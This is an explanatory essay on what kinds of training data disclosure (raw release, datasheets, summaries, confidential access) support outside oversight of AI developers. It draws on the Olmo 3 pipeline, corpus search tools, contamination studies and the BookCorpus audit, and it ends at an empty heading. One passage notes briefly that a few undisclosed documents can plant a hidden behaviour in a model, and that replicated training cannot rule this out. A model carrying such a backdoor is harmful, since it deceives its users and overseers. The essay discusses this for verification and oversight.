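# What kind of training data transparency supports outside oversight of AI models

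## What outsiders want to know about training data

Training data is what an AI model learns from. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it is mostly text: web pages, books, computer code, conversations, and writing produced by other models. Training data transparency means letting people outside the company learn something about that material. Developers used to disclose more. In 2019 Google released code that let anyone with enough computing power rebuild C4, the web text used to train its T5 models. Its 2023 announcement of PaLM 2 included only one sentence about the training data. Yacine Jernite traces this decline, at Google and elsewhere, in *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act now require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

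An aggregate summary of that sort, which gives totals, categories and main sources, is one of five options. A developer can also publish the dataset itself or exact instructions for rebuilding it (raw dataset release). It can fill in a datasheet, a structured document that answers standard questions about why and how the dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. It can give a reasoned explanation of what it decided, on what evidence, and why it rejected the alternatives. Or it can grant confidential access, which lets regulators, courts or vetted researchers inspect the data but not publish it. All five are meant to help outside oversight, meaning scrutiny by people whom the developer does not control and who can question it and bring about consequences. Whether they do depends on what those people want to find out, and therefore on how a dataset is made.

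### From web crawl to finished model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is one of the few developers that describe the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sets out every stage behind a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the institute also released the data. Commercial labs also use private sources, so the figures below illustrate the kinds of choice involved but are not a guide to their usual size.

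In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns general abilities by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. It also ran its own crawler to collect academic PDFs, with instructions not to bypass paywalls and to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers where they may go. An overseer might ask which sites the crawler favoured and whose refusals it respected. Closed developers have not publicly answered the first question. In the public summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes the range of its crawlers as "most forms of publicly available online data". *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) observes that nobody outside the leading labs knows how their crawlers select pages.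 Research on other crawlers suggests that this selection can tilt a collection towards older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

Filtering then removed about 85 of every hundred documents. A blocklist dropped spam and adult sites, simple rules dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language detector dropped whatever was not in English. Outsiders would want to know who wrote the blocklist and whose writing the rules wrongly discarded as junk. Next the team deleted duplicates, which cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It also removed PDFs that contained personal information, unless they were a type of document people write for the public. A conference paper could keep its authors' names and employers, while a bank statement with the same details had to go. This removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs that remained at that point.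 The team lists no such step for the web pages, a far larger pool.

The team then decided how much weight to give each kind of text, which is perhaps the least visible step. A classifier gave every web page a quality score. Its positive examples were mostly chatbot conversations and instructions, along with answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so a high "quality" score means that a page resembles those. To set the proportions of topics, the team trained many very small models, each on a different blend, measured them on a set of test tasks, and fitted equations that predict scores from blends. It chose the blend with the best predicted average score, which leans heavily towards science, mathematics and software. When the team switched to tests that stressed coding or question answering, the favoured blend changed accordingly. An overseer who wants to know why a subject is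 scarce in the data might therefore learn more by asking about the tests than by reading the text.

Repeating some pages more than others weights the data further. For each topic, the team drew a curve u(q), where q is a page's quality rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and u is the number of times a page of that rank enters the training mix. The area under the curve must equal the tokens wanted from that topic divided by the tokens available, and u may not exceed 7. In the team's plotted example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Two developers who start with the same pool of pages but use different curves could train on quite different texts.

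The next stage, which researchers call mid-training, is shorter. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve targeted skills such as mathematics. In Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from entries that the team labels synthetic. Some synthetic datasets carried licence restrictions because Meta's Llama models had written them, so the team had another company's model write equivalents. The team also generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems that come with MATH, a standard mathematics test. In a trial run, this material raised the score on MATH by 13.2 points. This is a legitimate way to teach mathematics, but a customer comparing scores would want to know about it.

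Post-training uses much smaller sets of examples, ratings and tasks to shape how the model behaves. The Olmo team first had its reasoning model imitate about 2.3 million worked examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, then rewarded it for answers that passed a check. Many of the prompts came from logs of real people's conversations with chatbots, and many of the answers came from models by Alibaba and DeepSeek. The team removed examples with unclear licences, examples that mentioned other developers, and examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". To keep test questions out of the training data, it also removed any example that contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test item, with exceptions for stock phrases that the team judged irrelevant by hand. An overseer could question the political filter, whether the people in the logs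 consented, or the exceptions for stock phrases.

In remarks to a US advisory committee, published as Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, Jernite proposes a minimum level of disclosure. Developers would state which datasets they used, the size and purpose of each, and where and under what conditions they obtained the source data. This would apply to pre-training, fine-tuning, preference and evaluation data. Jernite concedes that this information would not be sufficient for accountability.

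### Accountability needs a forum

A definition of accountability from public administration helps clarify what they would lack. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European officials, but the definition can also apply to a company.

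He insists on the last element, the possibility of consequences, because it separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information", even if no one ends up imposing them. He draws consequences broadly, from fines to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. A journalist can be a forum too. On this view, a researcher who finds medical records in a dataset can hold a developer to account, provided that the developer has to respond and that a regulator, a court or an angry public could impose consequences.

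Outsiders need more than access to training data to hold a developer accountable. Bovens counts openness as one prerequisite of accountability, but not as accountability itself, because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. The Olmo team is a good test case because hardly any developer has disclosed more. Its disclosure is voluntary, which Bovens's definition permits, since an obligation can be informal or self-imposed. But the team addresses its account to whoever downloads the files, so a reader who objects to the filter on political values can find it but cannot make anyone defend it. By contrast, a closed lab under a court order may show the public nothing and still have to answer to a judge about one particular dataset. Orr makes a similar complaint about dataset summaries, which let an outsider learn what a dataset contains but little about why the developer included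 it, let alone how to contest it.

### Who asks, and for what purpose

Outsiders turn to different forums because they have different grievances. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to ask a developer to delete their personal details, but as Hugging Face points out, they first have to learn what the developer holds. Data protection authorities seek the same information on behalf of everyone. Authors, artists and publishers want to know whether a developer copied their work, and whether it respected the machine-readable opt-outs that EU copyright law recognises. The European Parliament has called for "an itemised list" of every protected work used in training. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) includes that call in a survey of disclosure rules and finds that, as a group, the rules require less disclosure than enforcement would need.

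Data quality and bias matter to regulators of high-risk uses such as health care and criminal justice, to the organisations that buy systems for those uses, and to the patients or defendants about whom the systems make predictions. Independent researchers and customers worry more about whether test results are valid, since a model trained on the test questions may score well without being able to do the work. Labour regulators, journalists and some consumers want to know who is paid to label and rate data, and on what terms. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites press investigations of Kenyan annotators who did traumatising work without job security.

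The remaining purpose is to understand the model's behaviour. This matters to safety researchers and to any regulator who must decide whether a system is fit for release. Researchers disagree about how much training data helps with this. Jernite calls AI systems "first and foremost a representation of their training datasets". Shen and colleagues are more doubtful, at least about bias. They argue that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give minority views extra weight during training.

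Ordinary users come fairly low on this list, and survey evidence suggests that they would agree. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) asked 250 users, 94 builders of AI products and 56 policymakers to rate thirteen features of transparency. All three groups rated every feature as important, but policymakers valued information about training data significantly more than the others did, while users cared most about sources and citations in the answers they get. For all three groups, training data was among the features with the widest gap between importance and availability, although 112 of the 400 respondents could not say whether it was available. The researchers recruited the policymakers largely through their own acquaintances, so the policymakers' ratings are weaker evidence than the users'. Still, the pattern fits *AI System Disclosures* (2024), in which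 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that the content and form of a disclosure should depend on its audience, and that some disclosures should go to government in confidence.

### Levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures on a scale according to what the outsider receives. They separate documents about the data (level 1) from access to the data itself (level 2). The right-hand column of the table below shows where each form of transparency falls on their scale.

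| Level | What the outsider gets | Form of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, processing steps, presence of personal or copyrighted material | Aggregate summary, datasheet |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | How and from whom the data came, consent, licences, vendors, the pay of data workers | Datasheet, parts of an aggregate summary |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Confidential access, or a public lookup tool |
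| 2b. Subset access | Samples, portions, or instructions for generating data | Confidential access, partial release |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages | Raw dataset release, confidential access |

Shen and colleagues match each purpose to the lowest level of transparency that would serve it. A woman who wants to know whether a particular model was trained on her name and likeness needs membership access, which gives yes-or-no answers about whether single items are in the dataset. A statement that the data "may include personal information" doesn't answer her question, and no policy they reviewed requires membership access. Without it, she can still test whether the model reveals facts about her, but a model that reveals none may still have been trained on them. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample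 or the whole dataset. An inspector looking for forced or child labour needs supply-chain information. The dataset itself would be of little help, since a labelled image doesn't record what the labeller earned.

That last case shows that the levels do not simply build on one another. Shen and colleagues write that full access would imply dataset information, membership access and subset access, but they do not include supply-chain information, so a developer could publish every token and still tell the labour inspector nothing. The scale also measures how much a developer shows but not to whom, which is why confidential access appears on three rows.

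None of these includes a reasoned explanation. A developer can report its processing steps at level 1a by saying that it ran a filter, without saying why. In the Olmo 3 paper, Ettinger and colleagues justify their aggressive removal of duplicates with three findings from earlier research, and explain why a bank statement should be removed and a conference paper kept. But they list the filter on political values without giving a reason, and full access to the data would not reveal one.

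## The case for publishing the dataset itself

Advocates of publication argue that access to the dataset, unlike any document, lets outsiders ask questions the developer never thought of and check whether the developer's own description is accurate. Even full access may not reveal the developer's reasons. Jernite, making the first argument for Hugging Face, says that outsiders often have different priorities from the developer and can use a public dataset to ask questions that reflect them. They can also pool their work, since a web-scale corpus raises more questions than one team can investigate.

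Google's C4 illustrates both arguments. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that C4 contains no exact duplicates, because Google had filtered them out. But a plot of document lengths showed that some lengths were suspiciously common, and many of the documents with those lengths were near-copies generated from templates, such as pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each for a different number. A datasheet reporting that Google had removed duplicates would have been true but misleading. The same analysis exposed bugs in the first attempt to remove duplicates from *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens. A written account of that pipeline would have listed deduplication as a step whether or not the code worked.

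Research groups that build "fully open" models press this case hardest. *OLMo* (2024), the Allen Institute's first paper on its models, argues on scientific grounds that researchers cannot study how pre-training data affects a model's abilities with only the weights (the finished model's parameters). It names Pythia and BLOOM as the most open earlier models. The release described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) included the weights, all the training data, the code, the logs and thousands of checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

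The Swiss Apertus project, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, has a more political motive. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe language models as infrastructure and want public institutions to build them openly so that countries do not depend on a few providers. They extend openness to weights, data, code, recipes and values, and publish a list of every dataset with its version and licence.

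Requiring the dataset itself is stricter than the best-known definition of open-source AI, which comes from the Open Source Initiative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) notes that this definition requires open weights but only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data. One reasonable argument for the weaker rule is that a developer may be allowed to train on hospital records but not to republish them, so requiring the files would deny the open-source label to any model trained that way. The weaker rule suits people who want to build something similar, but it does much less for oversight, because a detailed description can be wrong and outsiders can't find that out without the files.

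### Searching a corpus that nobody can read

The training data for the largest OLMo 2 model contains 3.2 billion documents. Reading one document per second nonstop would take about a hundred years, so outsiders use indexes to search the data.

The basic tool is a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given point in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting points of all the suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix. The text "to be or not to be" has six suffixes, which in order are "be", "be or not to be", "not to be", "or not to be", "to be" and "to be or not to be". To count the phrase "to be", a program looks for the suffixes that begin with it. These are always next to each other, here in the last two places, so the count is two. The program finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 40 steps even for trillions of tokens.

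Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, works this way and can count a phrase of any length, but its index takes up about six times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cuts the index to 44 percent of the text's size by compressing it and storing only every 32nd entry of the list, from which the program can work out the others as needed. One machine with 128 virtual processors indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days. Searches are slower as a result of the smaller index. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a passage of a thousand characters can take 25 seconds. The team also runs a public web page for searching these corpora, so a journalist can look up a phrase without such a machine or programming skills.

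Other tools start from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds the pieces of it that appear word for word in the training data. In one example, the model writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system searches the training data for exact matches to parts of that sentence.

1. It finds the longest matches. For each token in the answer, the program looks up everything from that token to the end of the answer. The index almost never contains the whole of it, but the program can see where it would stand in alphabetical order, and one of the two entries on either side must share the longest opening with it. That opening is the match. The program rejects matches that run across a sentence or line break or cut a word in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
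2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training data, P = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ), and keeps the matches with the lowest P. Long matches with rare words score lowest. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's test, yields 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
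4. It merges matches that overlap and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer, and colours the highlighted text to show the ranking.

The user can then open a document about the Space Needle and, for most of the pre-training data, follow a link to the original web page to judge whether it is trustworthy. The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds on average. Most of that time is spent reading from disk, because the index is in 12 parts and each part needs 40 halvings with two reads each, for a total of 960 reads for every token in the answer.

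Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact from many paraphrases that the tool cannot detect. The top-ranked documents are not always relevant either. When they had GPT-4o grade the results, it judged 63 percent of those documents relevant. Exact matching also works poorly on lightly edited text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short ones that many unrelated programs share. A programmer could therefore search for her code and find nothing even if the model had reproduced it.

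### What the searches have found

Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten English-language corpora, including the training data of several well-known models. About half the documents in RedPajama, an attempt to recreate the data of Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. So were about half the captions in LAION-2B-en, which developers used to train image generators. Over 60 percent of the documents in The Pile, another popular corpus, were duplicates, but its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. Whether duplication was deliberate matters to an overseer, who has to read the makers' account as well because the files alone don't show it.

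The datasets contained a lot of personal data. The team estimated that mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual version of C4, contained 201 million email addresses, 4 billion phone numbers and 98 million IP addresses. When the researchers checked samples of 100 matches by hand, 92 percent of the email addresses were real, but only 66 percent of the phone numbers and 44 percent of the IP addresses were. RedPajama had an estimated 35 million email addresses and 70 million phone numbers, and almost all the matches in those samples were correct. A regulator could not have got these figures, or their error rates, from a general statement about the dataset.

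Leaked test questions are the most thoroughly studied problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and call the item "dirty" if at least 80 percent of those strings appear somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five well-known tests in four bodies of text. DCLM-baseline is a filtered selection from a decade of web crawls, and the last two columns are single crawls from early 2025.

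| Test | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The SQuAD figure is less alarming than it looks, because for reading tests the researchers searched for the passage, not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. The MMLU figure is harder to explain away. Across all the tests, 83 percent of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline had the question and its correct answer together, in the same form as in the test. The last two columns show that SQuAD's figure was 2.7 percent in one crawl and 33 percent in another from the same quarter, so a developer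 that discloses only that it used Common Crawl reveals very little about which tests were in its model's training data.

Leakage is not universal. Elazar and colleagues looked for 82 test sets in four corpora and largely failed to find 67 of them. Researchers also disagree on how to measure leakage. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports substantial contamination of BIG-Bench Hard in The Pile, where the table shows none. For each test, that study chose the measure and threshold that best predicted inflated scores, rather than requiring 80 percent of the strings to match. Because The Pile is public, a third team can rerun both methods and work out which measures leakage better.

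With closed data, outsiders have to take the developer's word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's own contamination check for Llama 3. Meta estimated that 95 percent of BIG-Bench Hard was contaminated and that this had raised scores by 26 to 41 points, depending on the model. It also classed 52 percent of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, as contaminated, with almost no effect on scores. These figures may well be right, but Meta chose the method, and nobody outside the company can try another on the same data. This is probably the best argument for publishing the files, and it applies even to honest developers.

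### What a release can leave out

Developers who publish training data have often published only the pre-training data, which is by far the largest part but can omit much of what matters. Ettinger and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model after each stage of training. It scored 23.5 on mathematics after pre-training on 5.9 trillion tokens, and 59.8 after mid-training, which brought the total to only 6 trillion. The mid-training data made up less than 2 percent of the tokens but more than doubled the score. An outsider with only the pre-training data would have struggled to explain why the model was good at mathematics.

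Post-training data is smaller still, at about 0.03 percent of the tokens that OLMoTrace searches. Yet when an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one of the model's calculations word for word in the post-training data. A release meant to help people investigate a model's behaviour therefore has to cover every stage of training.

Synthetic data is harder to examine than web pages, where an outsider can see who wrote the text and where it appeared. The important decisions behind model-generated text are the choice of prompt and model and the rule for discarding bad outputs, and the published file may omit all of these. An outsider might find a million polite refusals in a dataset and be unable to tell whether anyone instructed the model to write them.

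Even complete training data may not reveal why a model behaves as it does. The Apertus 1.5 models sometimes claim that another company made them, which the previous version did not do. Xu, Turki and colleagues had all the training data, checked the post-training portion carefully, and found nothing in it that conveys another provider's identity. They suspect that model-written text in the web data, or published reasoning traces from other models, passed on the trait through patterns that no reader would notice. If so, searching the data for phrases will not find the cause.

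Some data is also hard to publish in a lasting form. Many image datasets consist of captions and web addresses, and users have to download the pictures themselves. Pages change and disappear, so someone who rebuilds the dataset two years later will get a somewhat different one. Downloading the pictures can be difficult even at the outset. When the Apertus team downloaded its images, a small fraction of the addresses were on security blacklists, and repeated requests to them led internet providers to block an address that the whole supercomputing centre shared. The team had to stop and build a filter. Google's release of C4 as code also left users to rebuild the dataset themselves, and Hugging Face points out that some people with a stake in the data may lack the computing power to do so.

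Address lists also make it harder to check whether a developer respected opt-outs. The Apertus team excludes pages whose owners have opted out, even if they did so after the crawl. But some datasets record only the server that stores an image, not the page where it appeared, and the team says it cannot apply opt-outs by site to those. An illustrator who had opted out could not tell from the published list whether the team had respected her choice.

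Developers most often cite licences and privacy as limits on publishing data, and these concerns are reasonable. Publication makes personal details easier to find, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge of their own tool, and a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Some projects have partial remedies. Users of The Stack, a corpus of computer code, must keep their copy up to date so that later opt-outs take effect. The ROOTS team releases its full corpus, which was used to train BLOOM, only on request and for specific research needs. The Apertus team avoids much of the licensing problem by leaving out material whose licence forbids commercial use or requires users to share their work on the same terms.

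This caution also makes open corpora less informative substitutes for commercial labs' data. Journalists and researchers who cannot see a lab's data often study an open corpus instead, as the *Washington Post* did when it analysed C4 because it could not analyse ChatGPT's data. Jernite calls such substitutes "necessary but insufficient". As open developers grow more careful about licences, they remove risky material that commercial datasets may still contain.

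All these checks assume that the published files are the ones the developer used. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) points out that even the fully open projects cannot prove this. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit, and different chips add numbers in different orders. Anyone who repeats a training run therefore gets slightly different weights and cannot tell whether the cause is rounding or undisclosed documents, a few of which can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

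One solution is to fix the order of every sum and every document, so that an ordinary computer can repeat any single step of training and get exactly the same result. Many volunteers would each check some steps and together cover the whole run. This has been done for a model of 1.6 billion parameters. The method offers a much firmer guarantee than publication alone, but only if enough people check, and a developer has to adopt it before training begins.

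### How many models come with their data

Models with available training data account for a shrinking share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues studied downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Annotators recorded whether training data was available for 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models with available data received 79.3 percent of downloads up to the end of 2022, 58.5 percent in 2023, 53.5 percent in 2024 and 39.8 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8 to 43.1 percent.

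These figures describe what people download, so they do not show that individual developers became more secretive. Before 2023 the most popular models were mostly small ones that classify or compare texts and images. Their share has since fallen, which may explain part of the decline. But the study covers only models that anyone can download, and including closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude would make transparency look worse.

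Developers who publish their data do not always describe it well. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 models or groups of models on 24 points about pre-training. The 14 open-source entries met 16 of the points on average, and the 27 that released little beyond weights met about 5. Some of that gap follows from the grouping itself, which depended partly on access to data and code. But none of the 14 adequately reported which languages its data contained and in what proportions, or how far the data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model, and only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject or type of source. Anyone with the files and enough storage, time and skill could work these things out, but a patient group or a small regulator is unlikely to have those resources and would be better served if the developer calculated and published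 the figures.

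## The case for datasheets and other structured documents

Someone who has every file in a dataset may still not know why its makers built it, whether the people in it agreed to be included, or what the labellers earned. The makers usually know, and a datasheet is a way of asking them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposes about 50 questions, in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset.

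| Stage | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset, and who funded it? |
| Composition | Is it a sample of something larger, and is the sample representative? Does it contain errors or redundancies? |
| Collection process | Who collected the data, and what did they earn? Did the people in it consent, and can they withdraw? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the makers remove or change, and did they keep the raw data? |
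| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
| Distribution | Under what licence will others receive it? |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, is there a list of corrections, and will older versions remain available? |

Gebru and colleagues want a datasheet's questions to make dataset creators reflect. They recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, because a team that sees the one about withdrawing consent that early can still build a way for people to do it. They also want datasheets to tell users enough to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it. They give less attention to outside overseers, mentioning policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is included only as others who may find datasheets valuable.

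The questions are still suited to oversight. When the researchers tested drafts with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions in a separate section, so the researchers spread those questions across the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about the relevant facts. Makers should therefore state whether they notified the people in the data and provide the wording of any notice, so that a regulator can judge whether they acted lawfully.

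### Statements, cards and labels

Other researchers have adapted the idea for particular kinds of data or readers. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) adapts it for collections of speech and writing. A data statement adds a description of the speakers and labellers by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. It also specifies the variety of language, because language tools tend to work better for people who resemble those in the training data. Two surveys of conference papers had found that between 33 and 81 percent did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. Bender and Friedman also propose a short form of 60 to 100 words, so that everyone who reuses a dataset can repeat its main limits.

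*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a template, developed at Google, that adds layers of detail for readers with different expertise. The template covers 31 themes and splits each into questions of increasing depth. For sensitive attributes, for example, the first question is whether the dataset contains any, the next is whether the makers collected them on purpose, and the last is why they included them and how that might affect use. The teams that filled in the cards found the deepest questions hardest, because they had to put into words things they knew only implicitly.

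Dataset nutrition labels, modelled on food packaging, add statistics and warnings. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first version, which has seven modules, some of which software can fill in. Anyone with access to the data can make a label, and some modules could stand in for a dataset that its owner will not release. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version, in which the reader picks an intended use and sees the known problems for that use, colour-coded by whether a remedy exists.

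### Facts that leave no trace in the data

The best argument for all these formats is that they can preserve information that "cannot be inferred from the dataset directly", as Pushkarna and colleagues put it. Bender and Friedman describe a collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. The researchers who built it found the tweets by gathering search terms from feminist Facebook groups, adding others by intuition, and collecting the timelines of some prolific users of those terms. For part of the labelling, they chose experts based on their attitudes to intersectional feminism. This doesn't make the labels wrong, but someone planning to use them to moderate a football forum would want to know it and could not learn it from the tweets or the labels.

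Even a flaw that is visible in the data may need explaining. Google researchers who wrote a card for a set of 30,000 images reported that nearly 40 percent of the labels for perceived age were "unknown". Internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable, and asked what criteria the labellers had used. Such levels turned out to be fairly typical for this kind of dataset. The reviewers had to talk to the makers to interpret a figure that anyone with the data could have counted. The team began the card only after finishing the dataset, too late for the early reflection that Gebru and colleagues had in mind.

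Information about consent and labour is even harder to recover. Shen and colleagues point out that questioning a model cannot show whether people agreed to the use of their data, or whether a developer has reported its workers' pay accurately. If the developer doesn't document these matters, outsiders may have no claims to test.

### A datasheet seven years late

BookCorpus shows how much information can be lost when a dataset's makers document little. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced it in 2014 to help a system match scenes in films with passages in books. Google later used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Its makers had documented it with a short paragraph and six statistics. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) went through the whole datasheet template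 and answered the questions they could.

Bandy and Vincent first had to find BookCorpus, which was no longer public. A security flaw in its makers' website let them download it, and its word and sentence counts exactly matched the published ones. All the books came from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks, so they also collected the listings of 411,826 books there to see what BookCorpus was sampled from. They found three main problems.

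- **Duplicates.** The makers had reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were different. The rest were extra copies filed under other genres. In all, 2,930 books appeared more than once, and six of them appeared five times. A further 98 files were empty, and 655 fell short of the makers' own minimum of 20,000 words, which suggests that many had lost part of their text.
- **Licences.** The makers had described the books as free. But two versions of a notice forbidding redistribution, even for non-commercial purposes, appeared 111 and 109 times, and another notice appeared 788 times, telling readers who had not bought the book to go and buy a copy. Bandy and Vincent matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 now cost money.
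- **Genres.** Romance made up 26.1 percent of BookCorpus, duplicates included, compared with 16.0 percent of the Smashwords listings in 2021. Bandy and Vincent worry that a model trained on so much of it could produce explicit text or gender stereotypes in settings where nobody wants them.

Bandy and Vincent could not establish who had collected the books, when, or for what pay, or whether anyone had kept the raw files. They could see that someone had partly cleaned the text, but not how. They found no sign of an ethical review or of any attempt to ask the writers. One writer told a journalist, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". They also could not be sure that their copy was the version Google had used for BERT.

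The duplicates, notices and genres were found by examining the files, so those findings support publishing data as much as documenting it. The questions left blank are a stronger argument for datasheets, because searching the files would not answer them. A datasheet might also have helped with the duplicates, since the template includes a question about redundancies and the dataset's makers would have had to look for them to answer it honestly.

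### What developers write down

The largest studies of documentation practice are several years old. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 model cards, the equivalent of datasheets for models, on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models there had a card, but those that did received 90.5 percent of downloads. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, 17 percent on limitations and 15 percent on evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 percent while those of a control group stayed flat. The other 26 models did no better than their control group, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday.

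Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 30.9 percent of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a non-empty dataset card. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had every recommended section filled in, but the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1 percent of the text.

Dataset documentation has had the widest gaps on the points that make it worth having. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites against questions based mostly on the datasheet (*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, 2025, first published in 2023). Of the 100 pages, 92 described the contents and 95 described past uses. But only two of the 38 datasets about people had any information on consent. One of the 100 mentioned an ethical review, two named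 unsuitable uses, two described other ways the makers could have sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, and none had a list of corrections. Makers gave information much more often where the site had a field for it. On two of the sites, every dataset had a licence, compared with 48 percent of those sampled from Hugging Face.

But an answer entered in a field may be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced the licences of 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 70 percent had no licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face or Papers with Code, where developers look for data. The auditors cut that share to about 31 percent by checking the original authors' pages and papers.

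Hugging Face did list a licence for 569 of the datasets. The initiative's counts imply that only 260 of these were listed in the right category. Another 122 were listed as open to commercial use, but the auditors found that the authors' terms restricted it. For 175, the auditors could find no licence for the data. Contributors had often listed the licence for the accompanying code, mistaking it for the data's licence. Some of the mismatches may reflect a disputed decision to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competitors.

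More recent evidence suggests that developers still describe the engineering better than the risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90 percent of 100 model cards on Hugging Face covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while roughly 60 percent covered unsuitable uses. That sample is too different from the 2022 sample to show a trend. The study is also about model documentation, but the scores that Islam and Zaman published in 2026 show similar gaps for training data, even among open developers.

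### Objections and replies

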